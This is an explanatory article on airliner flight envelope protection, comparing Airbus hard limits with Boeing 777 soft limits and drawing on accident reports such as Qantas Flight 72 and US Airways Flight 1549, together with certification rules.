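# Flight envelope protection and the authority of automation over pilots

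## The flight envelope and the systems that guard it

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles, bank and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Flight envelope protection is a group of automatic functions in the flight controls that resist or prevent flight outside that range. On a modern airliner, software can keep the aircraft inside the envelope by moving the control surfaces on its own or discarding part of the pilot's command. Final authority is the power to decide what the control surfaces do when the pilot and the automation disagree. Airbus gives that power mostly to the software, as long as the system is working properly, and Boeing gives it mostly to the pilot.

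### The edges of the envelope

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle. This angle of attack is measured between the oncoming air and the wing's chord line, a straight line from its front edge to its back edge. It differs from pitch, the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. An aircraft that sinks with its nose level can have a high angle of attack, because the air meets the wing from below. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that value, the flow over the wing breaks up and lift falls rapidly, regardless of engine power. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose. *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for pilots, plots a sample wing section that stalls at 20°. The angle of attack on an Airbus A330 typically stays between 1° and 10° throughout a flight, and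 at 2° to 3° in the cruise, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), an Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on an A330 accident.

Pilots often speak of a stalling speed, but speed matters only indirectly. The lift equation shows why:

L = C × ½ρV² × S

Here ρ is air density, V the speed, S the wing area, and C the lift coefficient, which for a given wing shape depends on the angle of attack. An aircraft that slows down has to raise its angle of attack to keep lift equal to weight, and if it slows far enough it reaches the critical angle. The FAA gives the example of level flight at an angle of attack of 3° at high speed, 6° at cruising speed and 12° at low speed. For a given flap setting, the critical angle is the same at every weight and bank angle, but the speed at which the aircraft reaches it varies with both, so an aircraft can stall at any speed.

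Load factor is lift divided by weight, measured in g. In steady level flight it is 1. In a turn, part of the lift points sideways, so the wing must produce more lift to hold the aircraft up. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ, which gives 1.15 g at 30° and 2 g at 60°. Stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so in a 60° bank it is about 41% higher than with the wings level. The FAA counts an unintended bank of more than 45°, or an unintended pitch of more than 25° nose up or 10° nose down, as an upset.

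Engineers design airliners for about 2.5 g. Whether a hard pull stalls the wing or overloads the structure depends on speed, because the wing's maximum lift grows with the square of airspeed. At twice its normal stalling speed, a wing can produce up to 4 g. A 2.5 g aircraft stalls before reaching its load limit if it is flying below about 1.6 times its normal stalling speed, but at higher speeds it reaches the load limit first.

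Overspeed, the fast edge of the envelope, is flight above the maximum operating speed, which is 330 knots on the A330. Air loads grow with the square of speed, and the airflow changes near the speed of sound. The ATSB explains that a swept wing at high speed and high angle of attack may stall first at the tips. The centre of lift then moves forward, which tends to raise the nose further and deepen the stall.

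Two surfaces at the tail control pitch. The elevator is the hinged rear part of the horizontal tail, and it pitches the nose up or down at once. The stabilizer is the whole horizontal tail, which on airliners can swivel slowly to trim the aircraft. According to the FAA glossary, a well-trimmed aircraft flies hands-off at a given airspeed, with no need to hold the elevator deflected. On the A330, the elevator travels up to 30° in the nose-up direction and 15° nose-down, compared with 14° and 2° for the stabilizer. But stabilizer trim can overpower the elevator because the entire surface moves, and a stabilizer that runs far enough the wrong way can leave a pilot unable to raise the nose by pulling on the controls. A false elevator command produces a sudden jolt, while the effect of a false trim command builds up over seconds and becomes harder to overcome the longer the trim runs.

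### Fly-by-wire, control laws and limits

In older airliners, cables and other mechanical parts carry the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators, which push the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire replaces most of these links with computers and electrical signals. The computers turn the pilot's input into commands for the actuators, sense how far each surface has moved, and adjust the commands. This can steady the aircraft and reduce the crew's workload. It also makes envelope protection much easier to build, because every command already passes through software.

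A control law is the rule the computers use to turn pilot input and sensor data into movements of the control surfaces. Under the simplest law, the surface moves in proportion to the stick. Under a more elaborate one, the computers can treat the stick input as a request for a manoeuvre and calculate the surface movements that will produce it within set limits. An aircraft can have several laws, and when failures leave the computers without the data an elaborate law needs, they switch to a simpler one with fewer protections or none. The same pull on the stick can therefore have different effects before and after a fault.

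A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit with the normal controls while the system is working properly. A soft limit warns and resists, but yields if the pilot pushes or pulls hard enough. With a hard limit, a pilot trying to avoid a hillside can pull the stick all the way back without judging how much the wing will bear. With a soft limit, a pilot who has good reason to go beyond the envelope, or who sees that the protection is responding to false data, can do so by applying heavy force to the controls. Neither kind of limit guarantees that the computers have located the edge of the envelope correctly.

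### From sensor to surface

The A330's protection against high angle of attack, as the ATSB describes it, begins with a small vane on the forward fuselage that swings to line up with the passing air. The vane's sensor sends two independent electrical signals to an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which supplies airspeed, angle of attack, attitude and acceleration to other systems. If the two signals agree, the ADIRU corrects the reading for the mounting of the vane and the position of the flaps, then transmits the result 16 times a second.

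The three primary flight control computers each receive the angle from all three ADIRUs. One computer acts as master and commands nose-down elevator if the angle exceeds a threshold. The computer assigned to the elevator, normally the master, converts this command into a signal to a hydraulic actuator, which moves the surface. A second channel inside each computer, with its own processor and software from a separate team, repeats the calculation. If the two channels' results differ by too much for too long, another computer takes over.

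The pilot's input enters this chain at the flight control computers, which receive an electrical signal from the sidestick, a small hand controller beside the seat, and process it together with the sensor data. No cable connects the stick to the elevator, so a pilot trying to counter the computers' commands has to do so through the same computers. On Qantas Flight 72, a 2008 A330 flight that the ATSB investigated, the captain pulled back against a false nose-down command and the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The A330, like most aircraft types, also did not display the angle of attack to its crew, so the captain could not see the value on which the computers were acting.

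### Why three sources, and why two are not enough

A system that relies on one angle-of-attack vane is only as reliable as that vane. Many units detect their own faults and flag their data as invalid, so the computers can ignore it. The danger is a wrong value flagged as valid. The usual defence is to install three sources and use the median, or middle, value. If three vanes read 2°, 3° and 50°, the median is 3°, while the average is above 18°, which on most wings would mean a stall or something close to it.

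The NASA paper *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) explains why taking the median of three sources works when only one is faulty. A faulty value at either extreme is not selected, and one in the middle lies between two good values, so it is close enough to use. The A330's computers take the median for most of their data, but they did not do so for angle of attack, and on Flight 72 false data from a single ADIRU was enough to pitch the aircraft down.

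Taking the median hides a faulty source but doesn't remove it, so designers also set a threshold for how far a value may stray, and for how long, before its source is rejected. Healthy sources never agree exactly, partly because the computers sample them at slightly different moments. The threshold must therefore be loose enough to keep good sensors but tight enough to reject bad ones, and Butler notes that finding the right level takes extensive testing. If one of an ADIRU's values strayed too far from the median for more than a second, the A330's computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, without any message to the crew.

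If two sources remain after a rejection, and one reads 3° and the other 12°, at least one is wrong, but the two numbers alone don't show which. Their average, 7.5°, may also be wrong. Acting on the higher figure guards against a stall, but forces the nose down needlessly if that figure is wrong. Acting on the lower figure avoids this, but could allow a stall if the higher one is correct. Without further evidence, such as a check against airspeed and attitude, it may be prudent to switch the protection off and leave the flying to the pilot. Adding a fourth source does not solve the problem. Butler describes a system in which two good and two faulty processors disagree over whether to release a parachute, and the vote can easily go the wrong way.

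Voting also assumes that faults are independent. The A330 has one vane on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. In a sideslip, when the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes can read wrong by a similar amount, and a plain median vote would then reject the left-hand vane even if it were the most accurate. Ice, lightning, a manufacturing defect or a software error can also affect several units at once. The voting logic can fail too. Butler reports that most of the problems found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, were defects in the logic that managed the redundant channels.

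### Milliseconds and minutes

The A330's computers compare the three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. A pilot needs seconds to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it and act. The captain of Flight 72 pulled back immediately when the nose dropped, but finding the cause of a fault takes much longer. The ATSB identified two other flights on which an ADIRU of the same model began to send false data, and neither ended in a pitch-down. In 2006 the crew switched off the air data part of the unit after 30 minutes. In December 2008 another crew, following a procedure that Airbus had issued after Flight 72, did so in 28 seconds. That is very quick for people dealing with a stream of changing fault messages, but the computers make 700 comparisons in that time.

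The gap between how fast computers and pilots can respond is the main practical argument for automatic protection, since a stall close to the ground may leave pilots no time to diagnose it. The gap also works against the pilot when the data are false, because the computers can complete a wrong action before anyone on the flight deck understands it.

### How much failure regulators accept

Regulators set the permitted frequency of a failure by the harm it could do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how manufacturers can show that their systems meet the US safety rule, uses these classes above the level of mere inconvenience:

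| Class | Typical effect | Must be no more frequent than | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
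| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure means one event in a billion flight hours. Also, no single failure may be catastrophic, however reliable the part. The ATSB classed the Flight 72 failure as hazardous. It had happened once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. That rate, roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, was within the permitted range.

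These figures suit parts that fail at random, but a design error in software is present in every copy from the first day and stays hidden until certain conditions expose it. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so it looks for a disciplined process of checking requirements, design and code.

Safety analyses also assign no probability to pilot error, because the FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible at present. Where an analysis relies on the crew, the manufacturer has to verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. If the signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the required action, whereas it gives a sensor a failure rate. The analysis therefore depends heavily on whether that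 assumption, including the assumed reaction time, holds on a noisy flight deck with several alarms sounding at once.

### Four outcomes

A protection function can behave in four ways. It may correctly prevent a stall that the pilot was about to cause. It may respond to false data and push the nose down when the wing is nowhere near its critical angle of attack. It may fail to act, for instance because a frozen vane keeps indicating a safe angle as the real one increases. Or it may shut off when the computers detect conflicting data and switch to a simpler control law, leaving control to a pilot who may never have flown the aircraft without protection outside a simulator.

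A hard limit is most helpful in the first of these cases and most harmful in the second. To the pilot, both can begin the same way, with the nose dropping despite opposite input on the stick.

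## Airbus: limits the pilot cannot exceed

Hard limits entered airline service in 1988 on the Airbus A320, a short-haul twinjet with digital fly-by-wire controls. Later Airbus airliners, including the A330, A340, A380 and A350, also have them. When the system is working properly, the aircraft flies in normal law, the control law that provides full protection. According to Airbus, these protections cover angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank, load factor and energy (enough speed and thrust to keep flying), and no single failure removes them. Some combinations of failures do, and the computers then switch to alternate law, which has reduced protection, or direct law, which has none.

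### What the sidestick commands

In an older airliner, pulling the control column moves the elevator, which has more effect at higher speed. A pull that barely lifts the nose on approach can overload the wing at high speed. The A320's sidestick instead commands load factor, measured in g. With the stick centred, the computers hold 1 g, so an aircraft in level flight stays level. The further the pilot pulls back, the more g the stick commands, and the computers work out how much elevator that takes at the current speed. They also move the stabilizer, so the pilot rarely trims by hand.

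Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. A pilot who wants 20° of bank holds the stick to one side until the aircraft gets there, then lets go, and the computers hold the bank.

This makes accurate flying easy but removes a cue that the aircraft is slowing. A conventional aircraft that loses speed tends to drop its nose, and the pilot feels the growing pull needed to hold it up. An A320 with its stick centred stays on its path as it slows, because the computers keep adding elevator and trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted in its report on an A320 that ditched in 2009 that the aircraft gives the pilot no tactile sign of low speed. The computers restore the natural tendency to return to a safe speed only near the edges of the envelope.

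### Load, pitch, bank and speed

The load and pitch limits below come from manual text that AF330 posted in *A320 Protections* (2015), a thread on a pilots' forum. The speed threshold comes from FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for flight simulator users.

| Quantity | A320 limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps and slats in, +2 g to 0 g with them out |
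| Pitch | 30° nose up, falling to 25° at low speed; with full flaps, 25° falling to 20°; 15° nose down |
| Bank | 33° with the stick released, 67° with the stick held fully to one side |
| Speed | Protection starts at the latest 6 knots above maximum operating speed, or 0.015 above maximum operating Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) |

The upper load limit is the load for which engineers design the structure, and the bank limit follows from it. The FAA requires that the A350's limits let the pilot reach 66° of bank with flaps up and 60° with flaps down. A level turn at those angles takes about 2.5 g and 2 g respectively, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit. Beyond 33°, the pilot has to keep the stick deflected to hold the bank angle, and on release the aircraft rolls back to 33°.

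Protection against overspeed raises the nose and weakens the pilot's nose-down command. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350, this restriction applies above the design cruising speed. The protection also has a commercial purpose, because it allows a lower design dive speed. Airbus' *Tuning of High Speed Protections* (2023) explains that this reduces the loads on the structure and saves significant weight. The aircraft has to stay controllable and free of flutter up to the dive speed, which engineers must set above the maximum operating speed by some margin. A hard limit makes a large overshoot less likely, so the margin can be smaller. Test pilots fly the prescribed dives in normal law to confirm that the aircraft stays below the dive speed.

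The structure therefore relies partly on the software. If an airline wants to fly an A350 with the high-speed protection known to be inoperative, the FAA's *Special Conditions* on that system require lower maximum operating speeds, shown on the cockpit displays. An override button would raise a similar problem because it would let a pilot reach speeds that the designers had relied on the software to prevent.

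### The three angle-of-attack thresholds

Alpha is the engineers' symbol for angle of attack. The A320 has three alpha thresholds, in rising order: alpha prot, alpha floor and alpha max. Their values vary with the flap setting. On the aircraft that ditched in 2009, alpha prot was 8° and alpha max was 11° with the flaps retracted. Extending the flaps to the second position raised these two thresholds to 14.5° and 17.5°.

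When a pilot flying with ample speed pulls the stick fully back and holds it there, the stick at first commands load factor. The aircraft pulls up at 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, or 2 g with them extended, if it is fast enough for the wing to produce that much lift. The pitch limit stops the nose from rising too far. As speed falls, the angle of attack rises through alpha prot, where the autopilot disconnects, automatic trimming stops and the stick begins to command angle of attack instead. Centring the stick then commands alpha prot, and holding it fully back commands alpha max.

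At alpha floor, the engines automatically go to full go-around thrust. This function works from lift-off until the aircraft is 100 feet above the ground on landing, according to an earlier version of the FlyByWire guide. If the pilot keeps the stick fully back, the aircraft settles at alpha max, slightly below the angle at which the wing stalls. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to alpha prot and stays there until the pilot pushes forward to regain speed.

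In alternate law, the same full pull still commands load factor and the 2.5 g limit remains, but the system no longer keeps the angle of attack below the stalling angle. In direct law, the stick moves the elevator directly, and the pilot can stall or overload the aircraft.

### How the limits fall away

Alternate law usually follows a double failure, such as losing two of the three air data sources, or losing one while the other two disagree. On the A320, losing both flight augmentation computers, which damp unwanted yaw, also leads to alternate law. Direct law mainly follows the failure of two or three inertial reference units, which measure attitude and acceleration. If all electrical power fails, the crew can still keep rough control of the aircraft with the rudder pedals and the stabilizer trim wheel.

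Extreme attitudes also switch off most of the protections. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, a page from a training website, puts the thresholds at 125° of bank, 50° nose up or 30° nose down, with further triggers for speed and angle of attack. Stick input can't take the aircraft past these thresholds in normal law, but severe turbulence might. The computers then keep only the load-factor limit in pitch, and the stick moves the roll surfaces directly, so that the protections don't interfere with the recovery.

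A crew can deliberately put the flight control computers into alternate law by switching off two of the three air data units, each of which has its own button on the overhead panel. The computers then have only one source of air data and nothing to check it against. Airbus later wrote a procedure for blocked sensors that uses this method. Switching off or resetting both flight augmentation computers together also removes normal law. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a reworded checklist that warns A320 crews against doing this by accident when they mean to reset the computers one at a time.

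The crew can therefore disable the hard limit, but doing so takes time. They must first work out that the protection is at fault, then find and press two buttons while the nose is going down. Even with a written procedure, the A330 crew of December 2008 took 28 seconds to switch off a single unit.

Airbus is also making it harder for pilots to escape the software's limits. Since 2020, it has offered upgrades that carry some protection into alternate law, where pilots otherwise have to keep the limits in mind unaided. One adds a pitch limit in alternate law when the flaps are retracted. Another keeps the normal-law protections working, though perhaps less effectively, when an A320 loses both flight augmentation computers. Airbus presents these changes as a defence for crews who have lost track of what the aircraft is doing. That is a reasonable aim, but on an upgraded A320, one of the two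 ways to escape the protections no longer removes them completely.

### The argument for a hard limit

Bernard Ziegler, a former French fighter pilot, flew the A320 on its first flight and later ran engineering at Airbus. He was the main force behind the aircraft's fly-by-wire controls and hard limits. He argued that without protection, a pilot who sees a hillside or another aircraft ahead must pull hard enough to miss it but not so hard that the wing stalls or breaks. The pilot has to find that point by feel, under stress, in a manoeuvre that few airline pilots ever fly. With a hard limit, the pilot can immediately pull the stick fully back, and the computers discard whatever part of the command would stall or overload the aircraft. In his view, the limit lets pilots use more of the aircraft's performance because they no longer hold back for fear of stalling or breaking it.

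The case for these limits was also well developed by 1999. That year, Evans, in *Safety in Avionics*, contrasted the views of John Lauber, then head of Airbus' safety office in Washington, with those of Ron Rogers, an A320 captain at the Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union. Lauber pointed out that few pilots come close to 2.5 g in training, and he saw no reason to let them exceed it. When an Airbus pilot pulls fully back near the ground, the aircraft also retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. Evans wrote that the aircraft loses less height this way than when the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, and that about 100 feet is the difference between life and death in most crashes into terrain. Flight trials of Airbus and Boeing aircraft have tested the claim about height loss.

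Rogers replied that the structure has a 50% safety factor, so it should survive about 3.8 g, and that exceeding the design load does less damage than hitting a mountain. His side cited a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g in the recovery, lost large pieces of the tail, and landed safely in San Francisco. Rogers wanted a button on the sidestick that would add half a g with each of two presses, up to 3.5 g. Lauber answered that an Airbus would have given up height to keep its speed, so the 747's upset would never have developed. He also thought that pressing the button on the edge of a stall could cause a real one, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use it.

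The button's usefulness would depend on speed. Below about 1.6 times the normal stalling speed, it would add nothing, because the wing stalls before it reaches 2.5 g. Reaching the full 3.5 g would take about 1.9 times the stalling speed. At 1.3 times, a typical approach speed, the wing can produce only about 1.7 g whatever the software allows, so a higher load limit would not help a pilot about to hit high ground on approach. The extra g would matter in a fast descent towards terrain or in a dive like the 747's. Those cases are rarer, but Lauber conceded that there were probably circumstances the designers had not foreseen.

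Lauber also compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which take over part of the braking and stop a vehicle better than the driver could. Airbus still uses the comparison. Rogers replied that a pilot can switch the anti-skid off. The Boeing 777 has a single guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control, and the Airbus design has no equivalent.

### What the accident figures show

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. The third has electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, which began with the A320, adds fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that the fourth generation has 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the third. Airbus' *Accident Rates*, a web page based on the same data, reports an 89% lower rate of loss-of-control accidents that destroyed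 the aircraft, and no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the fourth generation in the past decade. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, so a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hard limits, because the fourth generation also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the generation's flights in 2025, but the published rates don't separate the two designs. At most, the figures support envelope protection in general.

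The generations also differ in other ways. Fourth-generation aircraft are newer on average, and more of their flying took place after training and safety management had improved. Accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway fell by 60% between the same two generations, and a limit on angle of attack has little to do with most of those. If whatever caused that fall also cut loss of control by 60%, the loss-of-control rate would have dropped to 40% of the third-generation level, but it dropped to 9%. Envelope protection and anything else specific to loss of control would then account for a large further reduction, of a little over three quarters. This estimate is crude, and it may attribute too much of the improvement to other causes, because Airbus credits part of the fall in runway accidents to fly-by-wire and to systems that help crews manage the aircraft's energy.

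A harder problem is that Airbus excludes from the loss-of-control category any accident due primarily to the failure or malfunction of a system, and counts it separately. If a protection function acted on false data and crashed an otherwise working aircraft, the accident would probably count as a system failure. The 91% therefore includes the accidents that protection prevents but could easily miss those it causes. The overall fatal accident rate includes accidents in both categories, and it is also lower for the fourth generation, at 0.04 per million flights over the past ten years against 0.14 for the third. But the third generation includes the 737 MAX, whose two fatal accidents involved an automatic function that pushed the nose down in response to false data, so even this comparison isn't simply between aircraft with such automation and aircraft without it.

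### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, took off from LaGuardia Airport and hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls and started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that can replace the engines' electrical supply. About three and a half minutes after the bird strike, the aircraft ditched in the Hudson River with its flight controls still in normal law. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

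The captain believed he was keeping a safe margin of speed, but the flight recorder showed that for most of the descent the aircraft flew at or slightly below the lowest speed that keeps the normal margin above a stall. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below that speed. Coloured bands on the airspeed display marked the danger, but he was looking for somewhere to land. The A320 also has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground proximity alerts suppress it, and 15 of those alerts sounded during the descent. Alpha floor could not help either, because the engines could produce almost no thrust.

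At 150 feet the angle-of-attack protection became active. Below 100 feet the captain began to flare, pulling back on the stick to raise the nose and slow the descent just before touchdown. In the last 50 feet he pulled harder, reached the back stop, and held the stick there for the final two seconds. The aircraft hit the water at 125 knots with its nose 9.5° up, descending at 12.5 feet per second. Its angle of attack was between 13° and 14°, about 3.5° below the 17.5° limit for that weight and flap setting, even though the pilot was commanding the maximum.

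A simulation by Airbus found that the flight controls had worked as designed and had weakened the captain's nose-up commands. Faulty sensors were not the cause. Data quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, put the two vane readings at 13.7° and 14.5°, close to the 12.9° that investigators computed from the aircraft's motion. A technical passage quoted in the same thread attributes the weakening to a term in the control law that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back. At 125 knots one phugoid cycle would normally take about half a minute, so the oscillation that the term was meant to damp had no time to develop.

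The NTSB found that the aircraft "did provide maximum performance for the weight and configuration at that time." This is hard to reconcile with 3.5° of unused margin, unless "maximum performance" means the most that the control law would allow. An FAA summary, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, states that the protection "inhibited the flare." It is unclear how much a fuller response would have helped. Airbus' ditching procedure called for about 11° of pitch and the lowest possible rate of descent, so the nose could have been higher, which would probably have softened the impact. But the NTSB attributed the difficulty in flaring mainly to low airspeed, which left little energy to convert into lift. In later simulator trials, pilots who knew what to expect met the touchdown targets once in 12 attempts.

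The protection may also have prevented a stall. Without it, two seconds of full back stick at that speed could have pushed the wing past its critical angle a few feet above the water, and the nose or one wing could have dropped. The NTSB credited the system with letting the captain pull to the stop with no risk of a stall, the benefit Ziegler had argued for. Nobody knows whether he would have pulled so far in an aircraft without hard limits, where a stick shaker would have been warning him of a stall.

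The case still complicates Ziegler's promise that a pilot who demands the maximum will get it, because the computers held back part of the safe range for a reason unrelated to stalling. The captain had no way of knowing this, because Airbus' training did not mention that the protection could weaken a nose-up command before the aircraft reached alpha max. The NTSB recommended adding this information to the training.

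### What regulators require of a hard limit

When an aircraft has a feature that the general rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that type. It did so for each limiting function on the A380. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR, a long-range member of the A320 family, list the general requirements for such protections. They must not unduly limit manoeuvring or interfere with manoeuvres needed in an emergency. They must come in smoothly enough to suit the phase of flight, and must leave the pilot in satisfactory control of path, speed and attitude. They must cope with gusts and must not impede recovery from wind shear, a sudden change of wind. Two protections acting at once must not conflict, and a brief overshoot of a limit must not be dangerous. If the aircraft leaves the envelope anyway, the protections must not hinder its recovery.

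None of this obliges the manufacturer to provide an override. The FAA notes only that some designs let the pilot override the limits and others don't. The only comment on the proposal came from the Air Line Pilots Association, Rogers' union, which supported it. A US safety programme to reduce loss of control was also neutral. It asked manufacturers to build protection into new designs but would accept "hard or soft limits," according to *SE040*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety.

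The rules for angle of attack are stricter. Under the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the same aircraft, no manoeuvre by the pilot may lead to a stall. The manufacturer must demonstrate this in straight flight and in 30° banked turns, with the stick held on the back stop until the aircraft settles. In clear air, the tests include the fastest deceleration the aircraft can achieve. With ice on the wings, they cover rates of up to 2 knots per second. The aircraft must not pitch up abnormally, drop its nose as it would in a stall, or roll on its own.

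A manufacturer that provides stall protection may leave out the stall warning in normal operation. The warning must return after any failure of the protection that the manufacturer cannot show to be extremely improbable. A crew may therefore get its first real stall warning just after losing the protection that prevented stalls.

The EU's certification standard for large aeroplanes, CS-25, requires a load-factor limiter in its normal mode to allow at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and 2 g with them extended, which are the A320's limits. A manufacturer therefore cannot gain extra structural margin by setting lower limits.

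These conditions mostly describe how a limit should behave when it is working. In 2014 an anonymous commenter on the A350's high-speed protection asked whether a pilot could counteract a malfunctioning limiter. The FAA replied that other regulations, including the general system safety rule, dealt with failures.

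## Boeing 777: limits the pilot can push through

The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, seven years after the A320. According to Norris (1995), it was the first airliner built in the United States to rely completely on fly-by-wire controls. Its computers guard against many of the same dangers as an Airbus's do, but with soft limits, which the pilot can push through. Boeing (2000) said in a press release that it based its design on the belief that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane." *Boeing B-777*, a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer (Bartley, 2001), distinguishes between envelope protection, which deters a pilot from exceeding a limit, and envelope limiting, which prevents it. By these definitions, the 777 has envelope protection but not envelope limiting.

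The principle also had a commercial side. The 777 has a conventional control column, wheel and pedals, and Bartley writes that pilots moving from older jets need no specialised training to fly it. In its press release, Boeing likewise promoted its flight decks to airlines as a way to cut training costs.

### Bank, stall and overspeed

A mechanical link makes the two pilots' columns and wheels move together. When the autopilot is flying, motors move these controls to match its commands, so the crew can see what it is doing.

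Once the aircraft reaches a preset bank angle, the bank protection uses a motor to push back on the wheel, so the pilot needs much more force to roll further. The pilot can still overpower the motor and bank as steeply as the aircraft will go.

In pitch, the column commands a blend of pitch rate and load factor, mostly pitch rate at low speed and mostly load factor at high speed. The computers hold a reference speed, which the pilot sets with the trim switches. They lower the nose if the aircraft flies slower than this speed and raise it if the aircraft flies faster. A 777 pilot who lets the speed drop therefore has to pull back on the column to stay level, which is a cue that the A320's control law removes.

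The stall protection builds on this. If a pilot reduces thrust and tries to hold altitude, the speed drops and the pilot has to pull harder on the column. Normally the pilot would relieve the force by trimming to a lower reference speed, but the computers don't accept one below a set minimum. Below that speed, trimming no longer helps, and the computers also make the column much heavier. If the pilot keeps pulling, the stick shaker warns of the approaching stall, but the computers don't prevent it. Pilots in the forum thread *B777 Flight Envelope Protections* describe the same behaviour.

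The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, also helps at low speed. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), an armed autothrottle engages by itself and adds thrust if the autopilot is off and the speed stays below a calculated value for one second. But according to *B777 FBW flight envelope protection* (FullWings, 2004), a forum post by a Boeing pilot, the stall protection doesn't work below 100 feet on approach or below 400 feet after take-off. If so, a 777 in the position of US Airways Flight 1549 would have had no stall protection during the flare, and nothing would have reduced the effect of the captain's pull.

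Overspeed protection prevents the pilot from trimming for a speed above the maximum operating speed. The pilot can still fly faster, but has to push against a growing force to do so.

The 777 has no comparable barrier at 2.5 g. The column gets heavier as the pilot pulls, but Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, points out that the pilot gets no signal when the aircraft reaches its design load. Rogers, the union captain who debated Airbus' John Lauber, wanted Boeing to add a warning, through the column or as a sound.

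### The disconnect switch and later types

A guarded switch on the overhead panel disconnects all three primary flight computers. Four simpler, mainly analogue units then turn the movements of the column, wheel and pedals directly into commands for the actuators. This direct mode has no envelope protection. The system also enters it automatically if all three computers fail. After lesser failures, such as the loss of all air data, it drops to a secondary mode, in which the computers still work but provide no envelope protection.

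To use the switch, the pilot must decide that the computers are at fault, then reach up and lift the guard. Boeing also relied on the computers when it sized the control surfaces. Bartley explains that the computers react much faster than an alert pilot, so the surfaces could be smaller and lighter than a conventional design would need.

The 787 and the 747-8 follow the 777's approach of soft limits, according to the magazine Airways. The automation around those limits has grown. Boeing's Mike Carriker, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2012, said that if both engines of a 787 fail, the autopilot stays engaged, powered by a small turbine that turns in the airflow, while the engines attempt to relight automatically. The 737 MAX, the aircraft with MCAS, has no comparable fly-by-wire system.

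### The case for a soft limit

Rogers argued mainly that designers cannot foresee every situation, and that a system that prevents pilot error may replace it with design error. His best example is the F-16 fighter, which had hard limits. Its designers' calculations had missed a deep stall, in which the aircraft stays stalled, and the software did not allow enough control movement to recover. The pilot's last option was to eject. The F-16 later received a manual override.

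His other examples are less direct because neither involves a limit on the flight envelope. In both, the crew lost something they needed because of an assumption that had seemed safe during design. In 1993 an A320 aquaplaned after landing on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its computers blocked reverse thrust until there was weight on both main wheels, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. On the A300, an older Airbus, a monitor reset the cockpit displays if the aircraft rolled faster than 40° per second, which the designers assumed would never happen. It happened during an upset, and the crew temporarily lost every display.

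Sensors can also fail in ways that defeat voting. Rogers cites Boeing's head of flight test, John Cashman, on lightning strikes that welded both angle-of-attack vanes in place. A hard limit that relied on such vanes might stop the pilot from slowing down enough to land. With a soft limit, the pilot would have to work against a heavy column but could still land. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, and Rogers thought it wrong to hold pilots responsible while software limited what they could do.

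The choice between soft and hard limits may also have depended on the controls. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, which suggested that a growing force works poorly as a soft limit on a controller that moves only a short distance. A column travels far enough for a pilot to feel the force build up. Airbus chose a sidestick, so it may have had little choice but to use hard limits.

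The benefit of exceeding 2.5 g is easiest to see in a dive. If an aircraft pulls out at constant speed V and constant load factor n from a dive at angle γ below the horizon, the height it loses is

h = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 350 knots in a 30° dive, this gives about 930 feet at 2.5 g and 510 feet at 3.8 g, the load that the structure should survive. In a 60° dive, the figures are about 3,100 and 1,800 feet. The formula ignores the time needed to build up the load, but the savings are far larger than the 100 feet that Evans thought decisive in most crashes into terrain.

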